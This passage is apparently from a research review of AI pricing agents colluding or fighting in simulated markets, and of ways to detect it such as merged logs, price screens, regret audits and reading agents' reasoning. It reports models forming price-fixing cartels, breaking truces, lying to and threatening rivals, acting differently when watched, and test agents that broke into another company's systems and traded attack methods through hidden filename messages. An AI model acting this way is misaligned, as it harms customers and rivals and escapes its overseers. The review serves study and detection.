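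When one seller used the cautious wording and the other used the aggressive wording, both still charged more than the competitive price. The seller with the aggressive wording charged less than its rival and earned more. An owner whose rival uses the cautious wording may therefore want the aggressive one.

The results have held up in part. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues reran the first wording with GPT-5.2 and found an average price of 1.79 and a profit gain of about 43%. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first wording and 29% with the second, whose average price was below that level. Wording therefore affected prices in this model too, but prices were not high under both wordings, as they had been in the original experiment.

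An owner can't rule out collusion by asking the model. ChatGPT said no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers.

### Did the agents fear a price war?

The agents' written plans provide some evidence about why they kept prices high. Fish and colleagues split the plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and about 60% of those 221 came from agents with the first version of the instructions.

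To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an early point in each run, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its other notes. The agent's next price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original run. With a sentence about undercutting instead, it was 0.038 lower. They erased the other notes in both cases, so the erasure can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

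The plans therefore influence prices, but each effect is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Fewer than 0.3% of the sentences mentioned price wars. Fear of a price war was probably one of several causes.

The agents also punished price cuts only weakly. With the first version, when one agent's price was 0.10 lower, the other's next price was about 0.01 lower on average. If the first agent kept its price down, the other's would eventually fall by about 0.02 in total. At this rate, if both sellers charged 1.80 and one cut its price to 1.60 for good, the other would eventually drop to about 1.76, and the first seller's profit would still be about 6% higher than before the cut.

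If this estimate is right, undercutting would have been profitable, and the agents were more cautious than they needed to be. But the estimate is based on ordinary price movements, and a sudden large cut might have provoked a stronger response. A forced price cut like the one in the Q-learning experiments would be a better test.

### Agents that can talk to each other

In Anthropic's pricing game, agents agreed on minimum prices through a private channel, which was explicit collusion, although nobody had asked them to collude. The game had groups of three to eight agents, which all paid a wholesale price of 10 and had instructions to maximise their own profit. In the first round, one agent warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

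The games without a communication channel are harder to interpret. The agents matched prices to the penny, which Anthropic calls collusion, but identical sellers in full competition would also end up charging the same price, close to 10. Whether the agents colluded depends on how far above 10 the matched price was, and Anthropic's account describes only the matching. Using the same model also doesn't always help agents cooperate. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same moment.

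The company Andon Labs tests models in a richer setting called Vending-Bench Arena, where each model runs a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. The models can email each other, trade and send money. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there to fix prices.

Collusion did not rise or fall steadily across later Claude models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models. It also did worse at running its business. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, published less than two weeks later, Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. A change in training might explain why Opus 4.8 colluded less, but the models differ in too many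 ways for these comparisons to show which part of their training mattered.

An explicit price agreement can easily fail when sellers have no reason to keep to it, as a contest between models showed in July 2026. The models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). Suppose 300 customers all buy from the cheapest seller. If all three sellers charge $2.15 and split the customers equally, each makes a profit of $65, but a seller that cuts its price to $2.14 while the others don't makes $192.

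TechFeed reports that Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) instead puts Opus 5 first with $11,182, but that figure matches the model's average score in a separate test without competitors.

The contests may also encourage ruthless behaviour. According to *Andon Labs*, a web page summarising the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions for that model's contest threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. Most shop owners presumably would not threaten a pricing program this way. But Anthropic's agents colluded when told only to maximise profit, so the threat is probably not necessary for collusion.

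### Which differences break collusion?

Most of these experiments pair a model with a copy of itself, but real competitors often use different software, data and instructions. Keppo and colleagues varied these one at a time in the two-seller market from the earlier studies. Their standard agent was a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They ran each pairing ten times.

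| Pair of sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Larger and smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Patient and short-sighted agents | 10% |
| Only one sees the other's past prices | 7% |
| Language model and Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Language model and Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |

A difference in model size hardly mattered. The larger model tended to settle on a price early, and the smaller one learned to follow it, though these mixed pairs took more than twice as long to converge as two large models did.

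Hiding one seller's past prices mattered much more, as theory predicts. In the earlier example where two sellers share a monopoly profit, if a seller notices an undercut only with probability *ρ*, its rival needs a discount factor of at least 1/(1 + *ρ*) for collusion to be at least as profitable as undercutting. This threshold rises from ½ if the seller always notices to about 0.91 if it notices one time in ten. In one typical run, the agent that could see both prices noticed that the other always charged 1.60, and settled at 1.55 to take some of its customers.

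The title of their paper describes collusion as fragile, but it looks more robust in their test with GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price. Differences between the agents reduced this to 36% when one was short-sighted and 42% when only one could see earlier prices. All three pairs still charged more than the joint monopoly price, which is just 31% above the competitive price.

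### Who raises the price and who profits

Lee compared developers using the cheapest Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek models available. In each run, four sellers competed for 200 periods, and each mix of models had 20 runs. Mixed markets had either two sellers from each of two developers or one from each of the four.

| Sellers | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Claude only | 79% |
| Gemini only | 72% |
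| DeepSeek only | 24% |
| GPT only | −15% |
| Gemini and Claude | 92% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% |
| Claude and GPT | −4% |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% |
| One of each | 2% |

GPT's figure is negative because its average price was 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and many customers stopped buying. A regulator looking only at profits could mistake this market for a competitive one.

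Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The average profit gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee notes that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also found that pairs from the same developer and pairs from different developers colluded similarly. The market with one seller from each developer was an exception. Its average price was 1.41, close to the competitive price of 1.33.

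Final prices seem to depend heavily on opening prices. Every Gemini seller opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. The sellers had not yet seen any prices, so this was correlated behaviour, not a response to one another. Prices usually fell from there, but Gemini and Claude almost stopped changing them after about 30 periods. In four of the 20 Gemini-only runs, prices stayed at 3.00, which the agents described as a stable cooperative equilibrium even though each seller earned less than half the competitive profit.

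When high prices persisted in a mixed market, the seller that kept them up did not gain the most. Gemini sellers charged an average of 1.85 when they faced DeepSeek sellers, which charged 1.79, but DeepSeek's profit gain was 87% and Gemini's was 59%. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee points out that a regulator looking for the firm that led prices up will find one that gained relatively little.

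DeepSeek could keep undercutting because its rivals rarely responded. After period 30, Gemini cut its price following only 22% of new undercuts, and Claude following 18%. These sellers kept prices high mostly through inertia, much as GPT-4 seemed to in the two-seller market. The agents' notes also give reason to doubt that fear of price wars generally explains high prices. DeepSeek mentioned price wars in 53% of its notes, possibly because it was in them, and Claude mentioned them in only 4%, yet Claude-only markets were far more profitable.

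### More sellers, new sellers and shopping agents

Keppo and colleagues also tested larger groups of identical agents. They report prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. But they compare every group with the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as sellers join. The monopoly price rises, because more products attract more customers. The table instead uses the competitive and monopoly prices for each number of sellers, calculated from the same demand formula. The last column shows how far the average price had moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level.

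| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 26% |

Collusion still weakens with more than three sellers, but less than the original percentages indicate. The price with five sellers is 15% above the competitive level, not 3%, even when measured as the average of the lowest final prices. The perfect score for three sellers may be partly luck, since their monopoly price is a round number that a language model might choose anyway.

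The number of sellers doesn't alone determine how well agents collude, because four Claude agents in Lee's market colluded much more successfully than Keppo and colleagues' four DeepSeek agents. But five sellers, or even the eight in Anthropic's largest game, are few compared with the number on a large online marketplace. The German evidence comes from local markets with only a few stations, which are closer in size to the experimental markets.

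Most of these experiments also keep the same sellers throughout, whereas high prices in a real market attract new ones. When Garra added an extra seller as a possible remedy, prices fell below the competitive benchmark. But that seller's purpose was to disrupt the market, and a newcomer seeking profit might choose to charge high prices too.

The pricing experiments usually represent customers with a formula, but real customers are beginning to use agents that compare prices for them. If such agents made customers two and a half times as sensitive to price in the two-seller market, the competitive price would fall from 1.47 to 1.20. The monopoly price would fall only from 1.93 to about 1.87, so collusion would cost customers more. Collusion would also be no harder to sustain if sellers punished undercutting by returning to the competitive price for good. Undercutting would win more customers,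 but the punishment would be harsher, so the required discount factor would stay at about 0.4.

Shopping agents may also have weaknesses that sellers can exploit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite Affonso (2026), in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit these agents' biases, harming consumers without any agreement between platforms and sellers. In the simulated auction of *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, where the buyers were also agents, the sellers used an optional chat channel to form cartels. One seller proposed that they all ask for 63, the most that any buyer was bidding.

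## When do agents fight and when do they collude?

Claude models have sabotaged one another over a shared server and fixed prices with one another in simulated markets, so the choice of model can't fully explain whether agents fight or collude. Five features of the situation seem to matter: how long the agents expect to deal with each other, whether one can get rid of the other, whether each can see and correctly interpret the other's actions, whether they can talk, and whether they share a model. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

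### Two sellers on one platform

Suppose two sellers' agents, A and B, offer the same product on an online platform and can see each other's prices. If both keep their prices high, each earns 50 a week. If one undercuts, it earns 90 that week and the other earns nothing, and a price war then leaves both with 10 a week. The market has a 95% chance of continuing after each week, so the agents can expect 20 weeks of business. Keeping prices high is worth 20 × 50 = 1,000 to each, while undercutting is worth 90 + 19 × 10 = 280. Agents that work this out, or learn it, will probably collude.

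Now suppose the platform will close in ten weeks, and either agent can file a complaint that permanently removes the other's listing. Filing costs 100, and the remaining seller earns 100 a week. If both file, the platform acts on whichever complaint arrives first. The table shows what A earns over the ten weeks.

| | B does not complain | B complains |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not complain** | at most 500 | 0 |
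| **A complains** | 900 | 400 on average |

A earns more by complaining, whatever B does, and the same is true for B.

The closing date alone would have started a price war. Nobody can punish undercutting after the last week, so both agents undercut then. That leaves no reason to hold back in the week before, and so on back to the first week. The power to remove a rival would have started a fight even without a closing date, because a complaint would be worth 20 × 100 − 100 = 1,900 and a seller with no listing can't retaliate. If the platform restored the listing after a week, a complaint would bring in an extra 50 at a cost of 100, and B could retaliate.

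Customers gain only from the price war. Otherwise they pay a high price, either to two colluding sellers or to the one that survives.

### Does a longer future make agents cooperate?

Experiments with language models partly support the theory about time. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each round had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of being the last. With the payoffs used, which match those in the first section, cooperation can in theory last at 10% and 25% but not at 75%. Google's Gemini models adapted to the conditions, while OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative even where this sharply lowered their scores. Each tournament ran only once, with models that are now old.

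A model may also need to be fairly capable to work backwards from a fixed end. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when a game had no fixed end, but did not defect in the last round when the end was fixed. Smaller models behaved the same way in both cases.

Agents that don't know how long a game will last behave less predictably. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models still cooperated about 90% of the time after 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma whose length was hidden. But in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents that didn't know the length seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play, which made the outcome unstable.

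There is less evidence about removing rivals. Xie and colleagues found that agents took over resources more often when they had permission to stop other programs, but their victims never fought back. It is still a conjecture that this power would turn colluding sellers into enemies. The vending-machine contests are a partial counterexample. The instructions quoted by *Andon Labs* include both a closing date and elimination, with only the most profitable agents continuing after a year. Models in these contests still formed cartels. They also broke promises, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) lists broken truces among Opus 5's tactics. Elimination came only at the end, so a cheated rival could still retaliate for most of the year.

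### Seeing a move and understanding it

Keppo and colleagues showed, by hiding sellers' prices from one another, that sellers need to see each other's prices to enforce high ones. Agents in a feud need to know why the other side acted.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, tested this with Gemma 3, a small Google model. Two agents played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each choice had a 10% chance of being accidentally reversed, and the other player saw only the result. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to probe its opponent. After that, one agent would return to cooperation just as the other retaliated, and by round 20 both had given up on cooperating.

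Agents told only to maximise their own score returned to cooperation after 22% of mutual defections when they could send messages, compared with 9% when they could not. Messages let the agents tell accidents from betrayals, which would also help a cartel whose members sometimes make mistakes.

### What agents do with a channel

These messages helped because the agents broke only about 1% of their promises to cooperate. Agents instructed to deceive broke 84% of theirs.

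Tirapongprasert and colleagues also ran a four-player game in which everyone benefited from a shared resource that somebody had to maintain. One deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 3.76 points a round when the agents couldn't exchange messages and 7.13 when they could, while each benevolent agent's earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The benevolent agents couldn't withhold the resource from the deceiver without also withholding it from one another.

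Letting sellers message each other clearly encourages attempts to collude, but the effect on what customers pay is less certain. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) set up a market with five sellers and five buyers, all of them language models, where the competitive price was $90. Sellers that could message each other coordinated more and asked for higher prices. The average sale price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, but the margins of error overlap. Sellers that could message each other made less total profit, though that difference is uncertain too.

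A message from an imaginary chief executive had a larger effect, raising the average price to $96.26. The message told sellers that management was tracking the average price of their sales and would decommission those with poor margins. This gave each seller a reason to hold out for a high price even if the others did not, so collusion may not explain the whole increase.

Experiments suggest that a communication channel makes it easier for agents to reach agreements, and that the agents' goals determine whether those agreements end a feud or raise prices.

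### When many agents make the same choice

Agents that share a model may make the same choices without agreeing to. Besides the 18 of 30 agents that named their code branch "mvp-game-loop", Anthropic describes several agents, in several runs of a writing workshop, that called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject. When each agent in a group had to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

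This correlated behaviour helps agents when they do best by making the same choice. Two sellers that independently open at the same high price have already solved the hardest part of tacit collusion, which is settling on a price without discussing it. Correlated behaviour hurts agents when they need to choose differently, as when they name branches, take turns in a queue or sell shares in a falling market.

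It also makes failures more likely to happen at the same time. Suppose 20 agents each make a serious error on 5% of days, and the system they run can cope with five errors in a day. If the errors are independent, six or more occur on the same day about once every 3,000 days. If all the agents err on the same days, the system fails one day in 20. The average is one error a day in both cases, so testing a single agent would not reveal the difference.

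The simultaneous defection in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma sharply reduced the agents' rewards, although their similarity could have helped them cooperate. If each agent had expected the others to do whatever it did, it would have been choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation earns a higher reward. Anthropic doesn't explain the defection, but one possibility is that the agents all used the same strategy for the final rounds.

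Anthropic expects agents in normal use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. It also expects them to remain more alike than people in the same situation would be, but its examples include no human groups for comparison.

### How large groups settle on one answer

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied groups of up to 1,000 agents choosing between two meaningless options. The agents started with random choices. One at a time, an agent saw what all the others had chosen and chose again, with no reward for agreeing. For nearly every model, the probability of choosing the first option followed

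*P* = ½[1 + tanh(*βm*)],

where *m* is that option's lead as a share of the group and *β*, the "majority force", measures how strongly the model follows the crowd. If 30 of 50 agents favour the first option, *m* is (30 − 20)/50 = 0.2. With *β* = 0.5, the next agent chooses that option with probability 55%, so the lead tends to shrink. With *β* = 3 the probability is 77%, and the lead grows. For small leads, *β* acts as the loop gain, and the tipping point is again 1.

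Complete agreement requires a stronger force, about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The measured force also tended to weaken as groups grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that groups stop reaching agreement at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. These models are old, and the timing results for GPT-4 Turbo include only one run with 1,000 agents, but more capable models could generally reach agreement in larger groups.

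*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) quotes De Marzo as saying that well-aligned agents can reach "collectively misaligned states purely through conformity". The experiment it describes can't show this, because neither option was wrong. Better evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic divided facts among four agents so that the facts they all shared favoured the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time.

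Agents can also converge without seeing the whole group. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 agents met in random pairs and each named one of ten letters, scoring points if they matched. The agents remembered only their last five meetings and didn't know they belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter by about round 15. Some letters won more often than others even when individual agents showed no initial preference.

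Critics argued that the models may have been repeating what they learned about such experiments in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) cites these unexpected preferences in response, along with small committed minorities that overturned an established convention. The dispute is about whether the agents invented the convention. It matters less for the risk, since agents that agree because they learned from the same papers will still act together.

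Group size can change which option agents settle on. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used models' measured probabilities to simulate large groups choosing between two words. For one pair of words, GPT-4o groups settled on the same word in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and essentially all with 1,000. For another pair, individual Llama agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more favored the other. Every group used a single model, so these results don't show what mixed groups would do.

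Sharing a model seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for collusion. Agrawal and colleagues found that a mixture of GPT and Claude sellers earned at least as much in total as sellers that all used one developer's models, though the margins of error were wide. Lee found no clear difference either.

Anderson describes a real case from 2026 in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The agents used filenames in a software store as a secret message board to share attack methods. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. Anderson cautions that the agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another.

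### Does preventing conflict encourage collusion?

Anderson argues that it is hard for developers to train agents that neither collude nor fight. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them readier to defer to each other, which helps teamwork but also makes large-scale collusion easier. Training agents to compete may instead lead them to exploit or threaten rivals. Anderson's main example is Claude, which lied, formed cartels and threatened competitors in the vending-machine contest after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents. He says these behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

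Cartels became rarer but did not disappear, although Andon Labs found no deception or power-seeking in Opus 4.8. Anthropic also blamed training in business skills, so the effect of resistance training alone is unknown.

The example is also weaker evidence for a trade-off between conflict and collusion than it first appears. Cartels became less common as Claude became less ruthless towards rivals, although business results visibly worsened. A single comparison between models can't settle the question, but this one suggests that reducing conflict does not necessarily encourage collusion.

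The trade-off over communication channels also depends on where the agents work. Agents helping colleagues in the same office have no customers to overcharge, so letting them talk does little harm. Competing sellers rarely need to talk privately. Preventing fights conflicts with preventing collusion mainly where owners compete and also share a system, as on the imaginary platform. Even there, the agents need to discuss complaints, not prices. A promise not to complain would also do little, since a seller could break it without facing retaliation. Taking away the power to remove listings would stop the fight more reliably. The collusion would continue, but customers would be no worse off than with a single surviving seller.

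Agents might also find it easier to arrange a truce than to fix prices over a channel that owners and outsiders can read. The agents in Anthropic's server experiment made peace through notes in shared files and asked for human help, whereas a price-fixing agreement is safer in private. This is a conjecture, and sellers could still collude through their prices alone.

Training is harder to tailor than a channel, because the same model may work for colleagues one day and for a competing seller the next. It needs to keep agreements with colleagues, refuse to fix prices with competitors, and tell the two apart. Even a model that recognises price-fixing as wrong may still consider it. In one run reported by Andon Labs, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", then later considered proposing it as "market stabilization".

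## How can unintended escalation or collusion be detected?

Testing an agent alone can't establish that it is safe, because the same agent may behave stably with one partner and escalate with another. Anderson points out more generally that a group of agents may lack safety properties that every member has. Yet as of August 2026, the safety reports that developers publish with new models contained almost no tests of groups. Anderson found only the vending-machine contest and, in the report on Claude Opus 5, some basic tests of what groups can do.

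### Joining both sides' records

When one company's agent keeps restarting a backup on a shared server and another company's agent keeps pausing it, the first company's log records a job that stops for no visible reason, and the second's records a disk that keeps overloading. Merging the two logs in time order shows that the pauses and restarts alternate.

Who is able to merge them depends on who runs the agents. The table uses the three settings in Reid and colleagues' framework.

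| Setting | Who holds the records | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | That organisation | The history is spread across many agents |
| Several organisations share a platform with agreed rules | Each holds its own, and the platform can require sharing | Records don't match up without common identities for agents |
| Agents meet on the open internet | Each holds only its own | Nobody can require the other side to share, or even be sure who it is |

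For shared platforms, Reid and colleagues recommend giving every agent an identity that others can trace to an accountable owner. Each company would also cryptographically sign its own agents' records and add them to a log that reveals any later change. A signature commits the company to one version of events, which another company's records may contradict, but it doesn't prove that the record is true.

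Small technical faults can still make the merged log misleading. If the two companies' clocks differ by three seconds and their agents respond within one second, the log may list responses before the actions that provoked them.

A complete log may not identify a culprit, because harm can come from many reasonable actions, none of them decisive. The log also doesn't show why one program undid another's work. For example, most of the apparent fights between Wikipedia's bots turned out to be maintenance.

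### Measuring growth and stopping one agent

With a merged log, an investigator can estimate the loop gain, the factor by which the response grows from one pass to the next. Suppose two agents stop each other's processes, and the numbers stopped in successive passes are 10, 12, 15, 18, 21 and 26. The number has grown by a factor of 2.6 over five steps, so the gain is about 2.6^(1/5) ≈ 1.21. An alarm based on growth can go off while the numbers are still small. But a count doesn't show whether the actions are becoming more severe. An agent that stops one process and then locks one account has escalated, although the count is one both times, so somebody has to rank the possible actions by severity.

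Activity can also grow because both agents are responding to an outside event, such as a rush of customers, rather than to each other. One way to check is to create a disturbance deliberately. Reid and colleagues suggest delaying replies, supplying contradictory results or making an agent unavailable, then measuring whether the system contains the fault, recovers from it or amplifies it. The tester knows when the disturbance began and how large it was, so its effects are easier to recognise. However, a system that absorbs a small fault may still amplify a large one.

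Another check is to freeze one agent's price for longer than the loop delay and see whether the other's stops changing. If bordeebook had frozen its price for the fly book, profnath's would have stopped just below it. If profnath had frozen its price, bordeebook's would have stopped 27% above it. Each price therefore depended on the other. If one seller had led and the other had only followed, freezing the follower's price would have left the leader's climbing. If both had been following an outside trend, freezing either price would not have affected the other.

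Switching off one agent to see whether the problem stops is a test that is easier to misread when there are three or more agents. If any two of three agents are stable together but all three are not, switching off any one of them would stop the problem. An investigator who tried only one might blame that agent for a problem that all three created.

When agents belong to different companies, stopping one requires the other owner's consent, and in a fast exchange there may be no time to get it. People may also miss the alarm, because reviewers who face constant alerts start approving them by reflex. Reid and colleagues suggest testing the reviewers too, by adding known failures to the alerts and counting how many they catch.

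### Trials before release

Finding a bad combination of agents before release is safer. Reid and colleagues propose that platforms provide a shared test environment and require every participant to enter its agents, starting with a few agents and a limited set of actions. A company without access to a shared environment can test its agent with stand-ins it builds for other companies' agents or with copies of its own agent. This is a weaker test because an agent may stay peaceful with a copy of itself but not with a rival's agent, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's war games.

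The number of joint trials needed grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten companies with one agent each have 45 possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three, so testing each combination 20 times takes 3,300 runs. Whenever one company updates its agent, 9 of the pairs and 36 of the groups of three need retesting. Joint trials can also miss rare events. If agents clash in one out of a thousand meetings, there is about a 90% chance that no clash will occur in 100 trials.

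Agents may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. To check for this, Reid and colleagues recommend varying only the statement in the instructions that tells the agent whether it is under evaluation, in normal use or unmonitored. If its behaviour changes, the trial results are a poor guide to normal use. Unchanged behaviour doesn't rule out the problem, because the agent may have ignored the statement and relied on other clues.

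### Screening prices

Investigators usually start with prices when looking for collusion, because it leaves no broken jobs or angry owners. A price screen is a statistical test for patterns that competition would rarely produce. Reid and colleagues suggest that marketplaces look for synchronised price changes and for bids that reinforce one another. Screens can work with public prices and don't require finding a message between the sellers.

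Prices often move together for innocent reasons, such as a rise in wholesale costs. Hotels in a business district, for example, all charge more on weekdays because they know that demand is higher. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) uses the hotel example to argue that no reasonable definition of collusion can forbid prices from moving together.

When collusion is rare, even a fairly accurate screen for it can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose sellers collude in 20 of 1,000 markets, and a screen flags 90% of those markets and 5% of the rest. It flags 18 colluding markets and 49 competitive ones, so almost three-quarters of its alarms are false. A screen is useful for deciding which markets to investigate, but a flag alone is poor evidence of collusion.

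Forcing one seller to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did, directly tests whether rivals punish undercutting. In a real market, that seller would have to accept the loss, and its rivals' response might be hard to distinguish from ordinary price changes. The test also misses sellers that keep prices high through inertia, as several language models did.

A regulator with a copy of the software could run the test in a simulation. But Hartline and colleagues point out that pricing programs take in so much changing data that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A program might also detect the test and behave differently, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did during emissions tests.

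### Auditing a seller's regret

Hartline and colleagues instead propose checking whether a seller's prices were reasonable responses to the market it faced. Their measure, calibrated regret, is the extra profit per round that the seller could have made by consistently replacing each price it charged with a better one:

*R* = max over *σ* of (1/*T*) × Σ [*u*ₜ(*σ*(*p*ₜ)) − *u*ₜ(*p*ₜ)]

Here *p*ₜ is the price the seller charged in round *t*, and *T* is the number of rounds. The function *u*ₜ(*p*) gives the profit that a price *p* would have earned in that round with the rivals' prices unchanged. A replacement rule, *σ*, might be to replace every price of 10 with 8. The most profitable rule gives the maximum.

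Suppose a seller whose product costs 2 to supply charges 10 in six busy weeks and 6 in four quiet weeks. The table shows the weekly profit at each price, with the seller's chosen prices in bold.

| | Price 6 | Price 8 | Price 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy week | 380 | 480 | **400** |
| Quiet week | **160** | 30 | 0 |

The seller's price in quiet weeks was the best possible. In busy weeks, a price of 8 would have earned 80 more per week, so the average regret is (6 × 80)/10 = 48 a week. A weaker test would compare the seller's total profit of 3,040 with the profit from the best single fixed price. That price, 8, would have earned 3,000, so the seller would pass. The seller fails the calibrated regret test because its prices show that it could tell busy weeks from quiet ones.

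A colluding seller charges more than the price that would earn it the most against its rivals' current prices, so its regret, the profit it forgoes, stays high. The seller can't justify its price by arguing that a cut would start a price war, because regret is calculated with rivals' prices held fixed. A program that never learned it could earn more by undercutting its rivals also has high regret, so the regulator doesn't need to determine whether high prices come from strategy or from poor learning. The drawback is that a program that is merely bad at pricing also fails the test.

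The audit would also measure some regret for the slower seller in the earlier example of unequal speed. Given its rival's actual price of 22, the seller earned 1,344 by charging 24 but would have earned about 1,365 by charging 21.33. A strict enough audit would therefore flag the seller for anticipating its rival's ordinary response, even though the seller had made no agreement and faced no punishment.

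### What the audit needs to know

An auditor can't observe how much a seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. In the 2024 version, the program must therefore choose every possible price with at least a small probability, and record those probabilities, the prices it charged and its sales. Suppose it charges 8 in a random tenth of busy weeks and sells 80 units each time. The audit divides 80 by one tenth, so it counts each of those weeks as 800 units and the other busy weeks as zero. The average over all busy weeks is 80, which is the correct estimate of weekly sales if the program charged 8 in every busy week.

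Measuring a pricing program's regret can take a lot of data. If the program chooses among ten prices, each at least 1% of the time, and the top price is 1, the formula requires about 6.8 billion rounds to measure regret to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. A program that changed its price every second would take more than 200 years to complete that many rounds. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, so many audits should need far less data, but the method suits busy online markets better than small shops.

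*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removed the requirement to try every price, since a shop may have good reasons to charge 2.99 and never 3.00. For an untried price, the audit assumes the highest sales consistent with the data. If the seller in the example could also have charged 9 but never did, it might have sold 80 units at that price in a busy week, as many as at 8, for a profit of 560. The audit would then estimate the seller's regret at 96 a week instead of 48. More honest programs can pass this version, but missing data can raise a seller's estimated regret.

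The regulator also needs to know the seller's costs. Without them, it has to accept any plausible cost that makes the prices look reasonable. If the product in the example cost 5 to supply instead of 2, charging 10 in busy weeks would have been the best choice, so the regret would be zero.

Hartline and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulation with two Q-learning programs. In most runs, prices settled at 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 under competition. One seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a pass mark of 0.006, the seller would fail if the regulator knew its costs and pass if the regulator considered 0.3 plausible. It could pass without misreporting its costs because its collusive prices happened to look like those of a less efficient competitor.

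### Reading the agents' reasoning

Language models can provide evidence that older pricing programs could not, because they write out their reasoning before choosing a price. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested whether this reasoning would reveal collusion. They ran nine models in the pricing market that Fish and colleagues used, with two copies of a model competing for 300 rounds, and repeated the experiment with three copies for eight of the models. They did six to ten runs per model with two copies and six with three.

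A separate model extracted claims about cause and effect from the reasoning, such as the claim that the rival's price affects sales. Lee and Park compared these claims with the statistical relationships they found in the data. They also classified each round's wording as competitive, cooperative or neutral, and compared it with whether the seller's price was below, above or close to its rival's previous price.

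The table shows the four models that earned more than the competitive profit with two sellers.

| Model | Profit gain | Match between stated and measured causes (1 is perfect) | Gap between stated and actual intent (0 is none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 0.89 | 0.23 |

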